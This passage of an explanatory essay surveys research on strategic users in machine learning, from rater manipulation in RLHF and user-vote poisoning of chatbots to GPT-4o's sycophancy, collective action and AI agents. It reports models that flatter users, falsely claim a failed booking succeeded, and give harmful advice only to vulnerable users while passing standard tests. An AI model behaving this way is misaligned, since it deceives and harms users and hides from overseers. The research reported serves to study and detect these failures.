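If raters choose A 60% of the time, the gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Next, the learner trains the model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the idealised version that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia analyse in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), the trained model gives answer y with probability proportional to

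π₀(y) · e^(β r(y)),

where π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the training.

The raters may be paid workers or the chatbot's own users, who vote with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that users' votes cost the operator nothing and that training on them serves its commercial interest in satisfying customers. But a rater who cares how the model will behave later has a reason to vote strategically.

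### Three raters and one number

Suppose a chatbot has a formality setting between 0 and 1, and three raters want 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. Each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to their own value. The operator asks them for these values and uses the average. If everyone is truthful, the setting is 0.5.

All three can do better by exaggerating. Reports of 0, 0.2 and 1 give an average of 0.4, and then nobody gains by changing:

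- The rater who wants 0.2 already reports the minimum, and a higher report would move the average further from 0.2.
- The rater who wants 0.4 has exactly that.
- The rater who wants 0.9 already reports the maximum, and a lower report would move the average further from 0.9.

The setting has moved by only 0.1, but the operator's records now greatly overstate how much the raters disagree. The operator would make mistakes if it used these reports to personalise the chatbot.

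If the operator uses the median instead, truthful reports give 0.4, and lying never helps. The rater who wants 0.2 can change the median only by reporting more than 0.4, which raises it, and the rater who wants 0.9 can change it only by reporting less than 0.4, which lowers it. The same argument works whatever the others report, so raters don't have to guess what they will do.

Both methods happen to give 0.4 here. If the raters wanted 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, averaging their strategic reports of 0, 0 and 1 would give 0.33, while the median would be 0.2.

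The median doesn't depend on how far the other raters' values are from it, so it stays at 0.4 whether the third rater wants 0.41 or 1. If a rater's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their value, the total loss is 0.29 at the median and 0.26 at the average of the raters' true values.

### Strategic raters in RLHF

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study k raters who each compare n pairs of answers instead of giving a number. A rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, and a strategic rater makes every comparison as someone with different weights would. A method is *strategyproof* if comparing truthfully gives each rater at least as high an expected reward as any such lie, whatever the other raters do.

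Methods that maximise the raters' total reward fail this test. In an example from the paper (feature names added), one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about warmth. The first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity.

| | Brevity | Warmth | Total reward if both are truthful | Total reward if the first rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
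| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 | 0.75 + 0 = 0.75 |

The lie makes the learner choose B. The first rater's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

With more raters, one liar can reduce the total reward to almost nothing. In the proof, all the other raters want the same answer but have mild preferences. The liar claims the strongest preference allowed, for a feature that nobody cares about, and this outweighs everyone else's preferences. This is a worst case, but it shows that a large honest majority does not guarantee a good policy.

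Preventing all manipulation can also greatly reduce the total reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that if a deterministic voting rule has at least three possible outcomes and nobody can manipulate it, it must always follow one particular voter. Suppose that ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and that they share a second choice worth 0.99 to each. Following any one rater, even one picked at random, gives a total of 1, while the shared second choice gives 9.9.

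Their own algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by assuming that the learner can adjust the average level of each feature independently. It has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, for every combination of weights within the margins.
3. Choose the policy with the highest reward under the least favourable of these medians.

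Given the exact reported weights, the learner would maximize each feature whose median weight is positive and minimize each feature whose median weight is negative. A rater who lies can change the median's sign only in the direction they don't want, so they gain nothing by lying. When the weights are estimated, lying can bring a gain of order √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly.

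The loss in average reward, compared with the best policy, is at most of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

with a similar coverage factor on the second term. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term constant, an operator that doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each.

The first term shrinks only if the median and average weights converge, as they do when preferences are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike emojis, with a weight of −0.1, and 40% love them, with a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.34, so emojis would raise total reward. But the median is −0.1, so the algorithm removes them no matter how many raters there are.

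These results are theoretical, and they assume independent features, which is a strong assumption for a chatbot because warmer answers are often longer. Other researchers pay raters for truthful feedback, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many real systems.

### How far one user's votes can reach

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that a malicious chatbot user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers could change the model's answers to everyone else. In their main tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from this user. In multiple-choice questions, the rate at which the model chose a false claim about a made-up animal rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

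Ordinary votes did little to dilute the malicious ones. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, so millions of honest users may not protect an operator.

The effect was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. It produced insecure code in 60% of these tests, but for the made-up animal and the financial news it mostly gave its original answers. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were malicious, only 16% of its answers contained the planted content. Under direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of answers, the effect also fell to 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in written answers.

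The experiments simulated the voting on two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, and the researchers could not test the safeguards of commercial systems. The results therefore show a weakness in training on unfiltered votes, but not that one person could exploit it in a major chatbot.

### Honest feedback that rewards the wrong thing

Feedback can also mislead a learner when nobody lies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the update made it *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

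OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it is unclear how much the votes contributed.

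The new model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. A/B tests that measure approval cannot detect a fault that increases approval, such as sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues model how training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees with it 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. The reward gap is then 0.41, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

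| Training strength β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Raters may be honest and still prefer an answer that agrees with a user's mistake, because they find it kinder or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem of shared false beliefs is worse when users rate their own conversations, because the person who made the mistake also judges the answer.

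Strategyproof methods do not help with this, because if most raters truly prefer flattery, the median rater does too, and the algorithm will produce it. Shapira and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 brings agreement back to 20% at any β. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in agreement. But the operator must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false.

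Williams and colleagues trained small language models on approval from simulated users and showed that this can teach models worse behavior than flattery. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, the booking system failed, and users gave bad ratings if the model admitted the failure. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful conversations, the first model stopped lying but learned to persuade users not to take the trip.

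In another task, only 2% of the simulated users approved of harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves and gave harmful advice only to them. Simulated users can't show how often real people reward such behaviour, but these experiments suggest that a model can learn it even if few users reward it.

### What OpenAI has changed since

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

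Long-term satisfaction may have the same flaw. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), summarises an experiment with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise, but they trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. One conversation is weak evidence about months of use, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model is good for users because they return to it.

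OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. If the same grader produced both the training signal and the test results, part of this improvement may come from answers that score better without being less sycophantic.

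Users then complained that GPT-5 was too formal. *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's announcement that it had made the model warmer, with small touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. User feedback therefore still pushed the company to change the model, but the company now had a way to test whether a change increased sycophancy.

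In October 2025, OpenAI published new tests for emotional reliance on its chatbot. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write its own version of the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI used this method to look for prohibited content, but an operator could also use it to look for sycophancy. The method holds users' messages fixed, as external regret does, so it cannot show whether people would confide more in a warmer model.

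### When the user and the learner want different things

So far, the operator has wanted to give raters what they want, or what is good for them. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* considers a user and a learner who prefer different models. In the simplest case, the learner's ideal model is a number w between 0 and 1. Only the user knows w, and the learner considers every value in that range equally likely. The user wants the learner to choose w + b, where b is a bias that both sides know. The user can report anything without penalty.

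Precise reports then stop being credible. Suppose b = 0.1. If the learner took every report as accurate, a user with w = 0.5 would report 0.6. The learner would start to subtract 0.1 from each report, and the user would exaggerate more.

A vague report can still work. The user says only whether w is below or above 0.3, and the learner responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user with w = 0.25 wants 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, so they truthfully say "below". A user with w = 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, so they truthfully say "above".

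As the bias grows, users' reports convey less information. With b = 0.05, users can credibly distinguish three ranges. With b between 1/12 and 1/4, they can distinguish only two, so the learner would learn as much from a thumbs-up button as from a 100-point scale. When b is 1/4 or more, some users just below any line the learner draws would rather say "above", and the learner does best to ignore the reports.

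When a model has many parameters, users may have a reason to lie about only some of them. If the conflict concerns one direction, such as how generous loan scores should be, and everything else is independent of it, users can report the rest exactly.

The paper tests its reporting strategies on four real datasets, including credit and school admissions data, with two types of model. When the researchers varied the bias, the user's average payoff was higher with strategic reports than with a learner that ignored reports in all eight combinations of dataset and model. Several gains were small compared with their variation between runs, and on the census data users did worse when training was noisy. The tests assume that the learner knows the user's bias, which an operator would first have to estimate.

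### How an operator can detect each failure

| Failure | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters exaggerate | Ratings bunch at the ends of the scale | Tell a random group that their ratings will not affect the model, and compare |
| One user changes the model | Answers on a narrow topic change while general test scores do not | Retrain without the accounts that vote mostly on that topic |
| Honest raters reward agreement | Approval rises while accuracy on checkable questions falls | Compare rewards for answers that agree with a false belief and answers that correct it |
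| The model exploits a few users | Very high ratings in sensitive conversations | Read these conversations separately for different kinds of user |
| Users and learner want different things | Reports nearly all favour the same side | See whether reports still predict something users cannot alter |

In the first check, raters who think their answers don't count may also pay less attention. Including some questions with obvious answers would show whether they do.

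An operator can check whether a reward model favors agreement with users before training a model on it. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question in which a user suggested something false, and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, so the check predicted the direction of the change.

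Exploitation of a few users is the hardest failure to find. In the experiment where 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests contained no users like the ones it had learned to target. Random sampling can also miss it. If a model gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with such users, those make up 1.8% of all conversations, and an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 16% chance of seeing no harmful advice. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations from the training data, which only the operator can do. Automated judges can help when the harm is obvious, but they often missed subtler manipulation, such as talking users out of a booking.

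## When users coordinate, affect one another or choose among learners

The users discussed so far have mostly acted alone. In a large population, an ordinary user acting alone can anticipate how a shared model will change but has little influence over it. When three raters set a chatbot's formality by averaging, each could move the result by up to a third of the scale. With a million raters, each could move it by at most a millionth. The malicious user who planted false claims in a chatbot was an exception, because they supplied hundreds of examples on topics that hardly anyone else had voted on.

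### Thinking further ahead than everyone else

Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025), in *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, ask whether such a user benefits from thinking further ahead. A *level-1* user responds to the model the learner has deployed. A *level-2* user assumes that everyone else is at level 1, predicts the model the learner will train on their data, and responds to that model. Users at higher levels likewise assume that everyone else is one level below them.

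Suppose a recruitment site gives a keyword w points. When the keyword earns more points, more applicants add it and it becomes less informative about them, so retraining changes the weight to 9 − w/2. If all applicants are at level 2, they respond as if the weight were already 9 − w/2, and retraining gives 9 − (9 − w/2)/2, or 4.5 + w/4.

| Rounds of retraining | Weight if all applicants are at level 1 | Weight if all are at level 2 |
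|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 6.06 |
| Limit | 6 | 6 |

Each round multiplies the distance from 6 by 0.5 in the first case and by 0.25 in the second. In general, if the retraining theorem guarantees a factor c below 1 for level-1 users, it guarantees cᵏ for level-k users. For a population split evenly between the first two levels, the factor is the average, 0.375.

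The limit is the same at every level. Once the weight is 6, the next weight will also be 6, so looking ahead doesn't change an applicant's action. An applicant who outsmarts the others can gain for a few rounds, for example by leaving out the keyword just before its weight drops from 10 to 4, but the advantage disappears as the model settles. In simulations with credit data, Zhu and colleagues found that mixed populations converged to the same model, and did so faster when more users were at level 2. An operator whose retraining meets the condition can therefore predict the final model without knowing how sophisticated its users are.

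### Steering a model together

In *algorithmic collective action*, a group of users agree on how each will change their own data so that a model trained on everyone's data serves the group. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups that plant a signal by adding a rare, harmless pattern to their data, such as an unusual punctuation mark in a résumé, and pairing it with the label they want. If the plan works, the model gives that label to anyone who uses the pattern.

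Let α be the group's share of the data and ξ the share of ordinary examples that already contain the pattern. For a learner that finds the best possible classifier, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner state the result as

S(α) ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α,

where S(α) is the chance that a random person who adds the pattern gets the desired label. The best classifier picks the most common label for each set of features. It can pick a different label for features with the pattern only if ordinary examples there at least match the group's. Ordinary examples with the pattern make up ξ(1 − α) of all data, so they can cancel at most that much of the group's share α.

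A group with 1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time if one in 1,000 ordinary examples contains the pattern. If one in 100 does, the guaranteed success rate falls to 1%, so a small group needs a rare pattern.

The researchers tested this on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model on 25,000 of them to predict which of ten IT skills each person had, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times with groups of different sizes. The simulated members inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words and changed their skill label to the target. Groups consistently controlled the model's predictions with less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés.

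More people had to take part when members could not change their labels and only those who already had the target skill inserted the dash. About 10% of people with the skill had to participate, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on the skill. The model then included the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. Both strategies worked better with longer training, because a model that fits the data more closely also learns the planted pattern better.

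The theory and experiments agree, which is good evidence about a learner that trains on whatever data it receives. But a real platform could delete an odd dash as soon as it noticed one. Users who change a label may also be claiming a skill they don't have, which a client would discover.

A favourable prediction also benefits users only through the platform's response to it. In a simple model by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a promotion adds a fixed amount to a worker's revenue, and the signal has no other effect on revenue. If promotion is worth $40 a week and the signal works 90% of the time, members earn an average of $36 a week more than they would with no promotion.

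Several groups may try this at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) extends the résumé experiment to two groups, each with its own signal and target, and *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives a theory for any number of groups. In the simplest case, two groups that choose different rare signals need not interfere with each other. If they choose the same signal but different labels, the best classifier predicts the larger group's label for inputs with that signal.

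### Who bears the cost

People may prefer to let others do the organising. Suppose that full success is worth 1, that the effort of taking part reduces a member's benefit by 0.2, and that non-members get 60% of the benefit of whatever the group achieves. If the group's success rate is S, a person gains by joining only when S − 0.2 is more than 0.6S, which means S must already be above 0.5. Hardt and colleagues conclude that somebody may have to invest in a group before it can sustain itself.

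Gig workers have faced this problem. *Sequential Offering in On-Demand Platforms* (2026) cites an April 2021 Bloomberg report about DoorDash couriers trying to game the app's algorithm to raise their pay. *Sync or Sink* (2025) lists studies of collective action by ride-hailing drivers, along with *Decline Now*, a computational model of the couriers' case. The model's title describes the couriers' tactic of refusing badly paid orders together.

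A made-up example shows how many couriers this takes. An app offers each order to one randomly chosen courier at a time, starting at $4 and adding $1 after every refusal. Group members refuse anything below $7, and everyone else accepts the first offer they get. The earnings below are for a period with an average of one order per courier.

| Couriers in the group | Average pay per order | Earnings of a member | Earnings of a non-member |
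|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $4.00 | – | $4.00 |
| 50% | $4.88 | $0.88 | $8.88 |
| 90% | $6.44 | $5.10 | $18.46 |
| 100% | $7.00 | $7.00 | – |

Members earn more than the original $4 only if over 83% of couriers join. Non-members always do better, as long as they have time for the extra orders. Planting a signal takes only a tiny share of the data because hardly any other examples contradict it, but a refusal achieves little if the next courier accepts. The campaign would help members sooner if the app learned from refusals and raised its opening offer.

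### When coordination helps

Coordination may gain users nothing, even if everyone joins. Zhu and colleagues define its benefit, B, as the users' average payoff when they choose their data together, anticipating the learner's response, minus their average payoff when each responds selfishly to the deployed model.

Suppose a delivery app predicts delivery times from the times that couriers log. Deliveries take 20 minutes, but couriers want the app to allow 30. One courier who logs 30 minutes changes nothing. If they all log 30, the model predicts 30, and their payoff, defined as minus the squared gap between the prediction and 30, rises from −100 to 0. The couriers succeed because the model is trained to match the logged times, accurate or not.

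Coordination has no benefit in three cases.

- **Identical aims.** If viewers and a recommender both want accurate recommendations and nothing else, honest clicks are already best for everyone.
- **Unrelated aims.** If the model can move only in directions that don't matter to users, they have nothing to gain by moving it.
- **Opposed aims.** If every gain for users is an equal loss for the learner, its response cancels what they achieve by moving the model.

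A shop's aims are opposed to its customers' when it charges more on whichever weekend day it expects to be busier. Customers who act alone move to the cheaper day until both days are equally busy, and half of them pay the higher price. Even a group of all the customers can do no better, because the shop will charge more on whichever day most of them choose.

For cases in between, Zhu and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that B ≤ Φ²/(2γ), where γ measures how sharply the users' payoff curves as they change their strategy. The alignment term Φ combines how much users would gain if the model moved away from its selfish equilibrium with how strongly their coordinated data would push it in the same directions. Φ gives more weight to directions in which the learner's loss is flat, because a small change in the data moves the model further in those directions. Zhu and colleagues' credit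 simulations did not satisfy the theorem's conditions, but Φ still correctly predicted which of two strategies would gain more.

### Why a larger group may do worse

A small group of customers can beat the shop. Suppose that 80% of customers outside the group come on Saturday, whatever the price.

| Group's share of customers | Best plan for the group | Members who pay the lower price |
|---|---|---|
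| 10% | All come on Sunday | 100% |
| 30% | All come on Sunday | 100% |
| 60% | Just under 70% come on Sunday | Just under 70% |
| 100% | Half come on each day | 50% |

Once the group exceeds 37.5% of customers, sending everyone on Sunday would make Sunday the busier day. In the credit simulations, too, members did best when the group was tiny and its aims were opposed to the lender's. A larger group influences the model more, but in this case the model changes in a way that hurts the group.

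Groups whose aims are partly compatible with the learner's can overshoot their target. If half of the couriers take part, they must each log 40 minutes to bring the average to 30. If the group then grows to 80% of couriers and keeps logging 40, the app predicts 36. The members would have to revise their instructions as people join, which requires knowing how many are taking part.

A large group with a fixed plan makes the learner's task easier in one respect, because its data do not change with each new model and only the other users cause further shifts. If the selfish users alone would give a convergence factor of 0.5 and 40% of users follow a fixed plan, the guaranteed factor falls to 0.3.

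### When users' results depend on one another

Drivers affect each other's travel times even if they never communicate, so a navigation app's advice to one driver has to account for the routes it recommends to the others.

Suppose two drivers can each take a main road, which takes 20 minutes, or a shortcut, which takes 10 minutes for one car and 40 if both use it. A navigation app tosses a coin and privately sends one driver to the shortcut and the other to the main road. The driver sent to the main road knows that the other is on the shortcut, so switching would take 40 minutes instead of 20. The driver sent to the shortcut would lose 10 minutes by switching. Both therefore follow the advice, and each averages 15 minutes. A random plan like this, in which nobody gains by ignoring their advice, is a *correlated equilibrium*.

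Alanqary and colleagues show how a learner can find such plans without knowing the users' payoffs. In each round, the learner announces the probabilities of its plan, sends private recommendations and sees what users do. Its regret is the total that users expected to gain by switching from the recommended action to the one they took. The algorithm keeps regret over T rounds to the order of nM log T, where n is the number of users and M is the number of possible combinations of their actions.

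Learning the payoffs themselves is harder. If users always choose their best action, they never take a road that is not the best under any traffic conditions, so the learner can't tell how bad that road is. Less careful users, who sometimes take any road at least as good as the recommended one, let the learner compare more roads. In the model, the learner can then recover each user's payoffs, up to changes that don't affect strategy, and the number of recommendations it needs grows only logarithmically with the desired precision.

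The factor M limits what an operator can do with these results. If each driver chooses between two roads, two drivers have four possible combinations, 20 have about a million, and 1,000 have a number of combinations that is 302 digits long. The method is better suited to a few delivery fleets or bidders than to a city's drivers, unless the operator can treat many of them as interchangeable. The learner could also achieve low regret by recommending a stable but slow traffic pattern.

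### When poorly served users leave

Users can also change the data by leaving. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a platform with 495 users in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. In each round, the platform can recommend something suitable to 40% of Group 1 and 50% of Group 2. Everyone else leaves, and new users replace them at once. The newcomers resemble the existing users, so they come from each group in proportion to its current size.

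If p is Group 1's share, it changes on average to

0.4p + p(0.6p + 0.5(1 − p)) = p − 0.1p(1 − p).

The first term counts those who stay, and the second counts newcomers. The share falls in every round, wherever it starts.

Suppose the platform chooses one percentage of sports content for everybody. Group 1 wants 20% and Group 2 wants 80%. After each round, the learner refits the percentage to its current users by minimising squared error.

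| Round | Users in Group 1 | Sports content | Squared error on current users | Squared error on the original population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 495 | 50% | 900 | 900 |
| 10 | 263 | 64% | 697 | 1,094 |
| 20 | 112 | 73% | 359 | 1,427 |
| 30 | 43 | 77% | 147 | 1,637 |

The operator sees steady improvement in its records because the people it serves badly no longer appear in them. The table understates the problem because it keeps Group 1's chance of a suitable recommendation at 40%, even though the content is moving away from what the group wants.

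Most of the decline comes from how new users arrive. If half of the newcomers always came from Group 1, its share would settle at about 45%. An operator can therefore counteract the loop by recruiting outside its current audience. To detect the loop, the operator has to track departures by group and test its model on people who have left or never joined.

### Learners that divide the users between them

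Users who leave one service often join another, so each service trains on the people who chose it. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which a user goes to a habitually preferred service with probability τ and otherwise to the service that predicts their needs best. Each service updates its model after every user it serves.

Suppose a film service's users are all documentary fans. It predicts their ratings well but has never learned what comedy fans like. Comedy fans who compare services go elsewhere, so the service never gets the data it needs to attract them. Narang and colleagues call this the *overspecialization trap*.

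They prove that the trap can be arbitrarily bad when τ is at least one half. For any two levels of error, there is a market in which one model would keep its error on the whole population below the lower level, but some learner's error ends up above the higher one. The learners still converge, because training tends to reduce their total error on the users they serve. As with the shrinking Group 1, that total excludes the users they fail to attract.

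If every user finds a service that suits them, a market of specialists may serve people better than several copies of one general model. Specialisation becomes a problem for a provider that wants to grow, and for users who stay with a familiar service even though it serves them badly.

The proposed remedy is *peer-model probing*. The learner takes descriptions of people from the whole population, queries competitors' models for predictions about them, and trains on those predictions along with its own users' data. The predictions have to be good, and whether they are depends on what the learner knows about its competitors.

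| What the learner knows | Whom it asks | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual competitors | All learners, taking the median answer | More than half are close to the best overall model |
| Which service leads the market | The leader | The leader predicts well for the whole population |
| A set of promising competitors | That set, taking the median answer | More than half of the set are close to the best overall model |
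| Which service each person prefers | The preferred service | Each service has learned to predict for its own users |

The last option works even if no competitor is good at everything, because the learner combines specialists. Narang and colleagues tested it with five simulated learners that predicted employment from census records of 38,221 people in Alabama. Probing raised one learner's accuracy on the whole population from about 60% to about 78%, roughly one percentage point below that of a model trained on everybody. On film ratings from 69,474 users, probing reduced a learner's squared error from about 6.2 to 3.5. In a separate test on the census data, 50 probe queries produced most of the gain.

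These experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for how common the trap is. The researchers assigned people to preferred services by grouping similar people together, which creates the kind of division that leads to specialisation. The guarantees cover only models that are linear in known features, although a small neural network behaved similarly. The learner also probes its competitors just once, before they adapt. The paper leaves open whether services might become unstable if they all kept training on each other's changing answers. Competitors may also refuse the access to their models that probing requires.

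Competition can also weaken the response a learner has to account for. In a simple model Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, two firms with interchangeable services are enough to reduce performative power to zero, because users can leave instead of adapting.

### Users who act through their own AI agents

Advertisers and traders increasingly let software act for them. The user enters a goal, such as what a click is worth, and a learning agent then chooses the bids. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, show that users can often do better by misreporting that goal, even though the agent optimises whatever goal it receives.

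In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product, and each firm's agent decides how much to produce. With the example's numbers scaled up, the price is $100 minus $1 for every unit the two firms produce, and each unit costs $50 to make. Each firm tells its agent a cost, and the agents then play repeatedly until they reach the equilibrium for the reported costs.

| Reported costs | Units produced | Price | Firm 1's true profit | Firm 2's true profit |
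|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 and $50 | 16.7 and 16.7 | $66.70 | $278 | $278 |
| $37.50 and $50 | 25 and 12.5 | $62.50 | $312.50 | $156 |
| $40 and $40 | 20 and 20 | $60.00 | $200 | $200 |

Firm 1 understates its cost, so its agent produces more than is profitable at the rival's current output. The rival's agent learns to produce less, which more than makes up for the loss. Firm 1 in effect becomes a Stackelberg leader, which its agent could not do alone because it only responds to what the other agent has done. When both firms lie (last row), both earn less than if they had told the truth, but their customers pay a lower price.

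The reports of $40 are an equilibrium, so neither firm gains if it alone returns to the truth. A learner that used these reports as data on production costs would be wrong by 20%. Lying does not always hurt the users as a group. Kolumbus and Nisan give another game in which it leaves both better off. They also report that users prefer to be truthful to their agents in first-price auctions, where bidders normally have a reason to bid below their true value. In second-price auctions, which normally reward honest bids, users have an incentive to lie to their agents. So an operator can't assume that a rule that makes people honest will still do so when they act through agents.

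### A few providers advising many people

When many people use the same AI system, they may act alike without agreeing to. A single decision-maker can then matter even when there are many users, because a provider that advises 30% of them controls as much data as a group of that size, without having to recruit members. Online advertising already works similarly. Advertisers set budgets and goals, but a few intermediaries do most of the bidding.

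*Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies providers that each try to maximise their own clients' average payoff. Clients meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets −2, and if both defect, each gets −4. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. People who decide for themselves will all defect, since defecting is better whatever the other person does.

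Now suppose one provider advises 90% of people and another advises 10%. A client of the large provider usually meets another of its clients, so that provider does best to tell everyone to cooperate. The small provider's clients mostly meet these cooperators, so it tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3, and the small provider's average 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. Both groups average better than the −4 from mutual defection, but the small provider's clients gain most. If many people switched to the small provider, its clients would have fewer cooperators to exploit, but the model leaves this out by fixing each provider's share.

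The effect of a provider's size depends on the game. In a game that rewards people for choosing what the majority chooses, the larger provider's clients do better, while in another game a medium-sized provider does best. If each provider advises people in only one role, such as only buyers or only sellers, the possible outcomes are the same as without providers.

Over many rounds, patient providers can sustain almost any outcome in which each does better than the worst the others could force on it. Providers see what people did but not who advised them, so it is difficult to identify one that breaks the arrangement. In the proof by Shaki and colleagues, providers take turns under review. The provider under review occasionally deviates as a test, at secret, random times. If a deviation is larger than that provider could have caused alone, another provider must be involved, and the review moves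 on. If deviations are too frequent but never exceed that limit, the others punish the provider under review.

The theorem also covers harmful cooperation, such as sellers' advisers keeping prices high. It shows that such arrangements are possible, but not which one will emerge. It assumes that clients always follow the advice and that providers pursue their clients' interests, and the paper presents no experiments. For a learner that gathers data from advised users, the more immediate risk is that thousands of apparently separate choices come from one source. An operator can look for this by checking whether many users change their behaviour on the day a provider updates its model.
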